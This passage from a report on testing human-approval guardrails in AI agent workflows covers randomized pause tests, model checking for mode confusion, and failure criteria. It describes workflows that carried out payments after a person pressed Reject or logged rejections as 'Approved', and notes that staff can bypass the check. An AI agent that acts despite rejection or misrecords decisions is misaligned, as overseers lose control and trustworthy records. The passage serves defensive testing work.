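Automatically generated tests can cover arrangements that nobody thought of and help developers locate gaps in a safeguard. Khan created 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval request. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the request ran during the pause, but none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

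Existing benchmarks could provide realistic tasks for testing guardrails. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a human expert can take over professional software from an agent, correct a mistake and hand control back. Testers could plant a forbidden action in the expert's part of the work to see whether the guardrails still apply.

### Using model checking to find mode confusion

Testing every sequence of interventions soon becomes impractical. In the payment system, two interventions in a row give 720 combinations (4 × 6 × 6 × 5), and three give 4,320. Model checking can search such sequences automatically. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program explores every state the system can reach.

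The computer scientist John Rushby applied this method to confusion about modes. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) deals with cockpit automation. *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes two models, one of the machine and one of what its operator believes about it. The program looks for any sequence of events after which the two models differ. Each sequence it finds points to a place where the design, training or procedures may need to change.

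For the payment system, the machine's model could record two facts: whether the check has passed, and whether anyone has edited the payment since. The reviewer's model is simpler. They believe that a green "checked" label applies to the payment on the screen. The program would find this sequence:

1. The agent drafts a payment of $4,800.
2. The check passes, and the label turns green.
3. The reviewer changes the amount to $48,000.
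4. The label stays green, although nothing has checked the new amount.

One fix is to clear the label after every edit. The engineer can then rerun the search to see whether the same problem can arise another way, such as when a colleague changes the supplier's bank details in a different window.

The model of the reviewer doesn't have to be perfect. An engineer can base it on the user guide, and any mismatch the program finds could then affect everyone who learned from that guide. But the search finds only problems that the models can represent. If the machine's model leaves out the second window, the search will miss any problem that involves it.

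The method also works for cars. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 23 transitions where the same specification could lead to different behaviour, and traced them to three major ambiguities. In another check, they found 52 transitions that broke at least one rule about how clearly the car shows its state to the driver.

Khan checked a model of the approval gate across about 75 million states. Because a correct model doesn't guarantee correct software, Khan then compared the real program with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. Few companies will do this much checking for an office tool, but a small model like the one above takes little work and can reveal design faults before anyone writes the program.

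### What testers should record and what counts as a failure

For each test, Deng and colleagues recorded the person's decision, the action the model requested, the action the software started, and what actually changed. Comparing these shows where a failure began. If the model never requested an approved payment, the problem lies with the model or its instructions. If the model requested the payment but it never started, the problem lies with the surrounding software. The tester should also record the mode, which guardrails ran and on which version of the action, who wrote each part, and what the screen showed.

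A test of shared control should count each of these as a failure:

- a blocked or rejected action takes effect;
- an approved action that is still valid doesn't happen, or happens twice;
- an action takes effect after the system has confirmed a stop;
- the screen shows a guardrail as active when it isn't checking the current action;
- the record attributes a person's change to the agent, or the agent's to the person.

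The second item keeps a useless system from passing. Deng and colleagues included an agent that never acted, which avoided all 100 forbidden actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. The three real models they tested also took no forbidden actions, and together completed 293 of 300 approved ones.

Testers should check what a workflow does after the person answers, rather than whether an approval step exists. Deng and colleagues also ran 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Four carried out the action after the person pressed Reject. Three never read the person's answer, and the fourth recorded a rejected item as "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that checked only for an approval step.

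Testers should decide what counts as a failure before they run anything, as Khan did. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a surprising result as intended behaviour.

### What this design costs

The software adds very little delay. Santos-Grueiro measured less than a millisecond of extra time on average, and Khan measured about one millisecond for each change. Waiting for people takes much longer. If a company makes 1,000 payments a month and 20 of them each need a five-minute override, staff spend 100 minutes a month on overrides, and those 20 payments also have to wait for somebody to respond.

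A strict check can refuse harmless actions. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, any change to the ticket invalidated the approval, even a change to a field the agent had never read, so the check refused three or four harmless changes for each model. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change invalidated the other 15 approvals. The company could tie approvals only to the facts that matter, such as the invoice amount and the bank account, but if it leaves out an important fact, the check won't detect changes to it.

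Reusing old approvals could save time, but it works well only when the new case matches the old one. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed past decisions and found that reusing approvals for exact matches would have avoided only 0.9% of code reviews. For translations, a looser rule skipped review of short passages considered low-risk. In about 63% of the extra cases it let through, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's decision. Many of those differences may have been matters of style, but a company shouldn't assume a rule is safe because the cases look simple.

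**Privacy.** A guardrail that covers people as well as agents monitors employees. A log of every edit could help the company find the cause of a wrong payment, but a manager could also use it to count each person's mistakes. The company can reduce the intrusion by logging only actions with outside effects, limiting who can read the log, and deleting it after a fixed time. Shahid and colleagues also suggest keeping sensitive content out of the permanent log, which would hold only a reference to the content and its digital fingerprint.

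If the guardrail is slow or often wrong, the reviewer can pay the invoice on the bank's website instead, where the $5,000 check in the agent's software doesn't run. Setting the limit at the bank as well would cover both routes, although the bank may not be able to see the invoice or the reason for an override. The company can also compare its bank statement with the agent's log each month to see how often people pay outside the tool. Asking those people why may reveal which check needs fixing.
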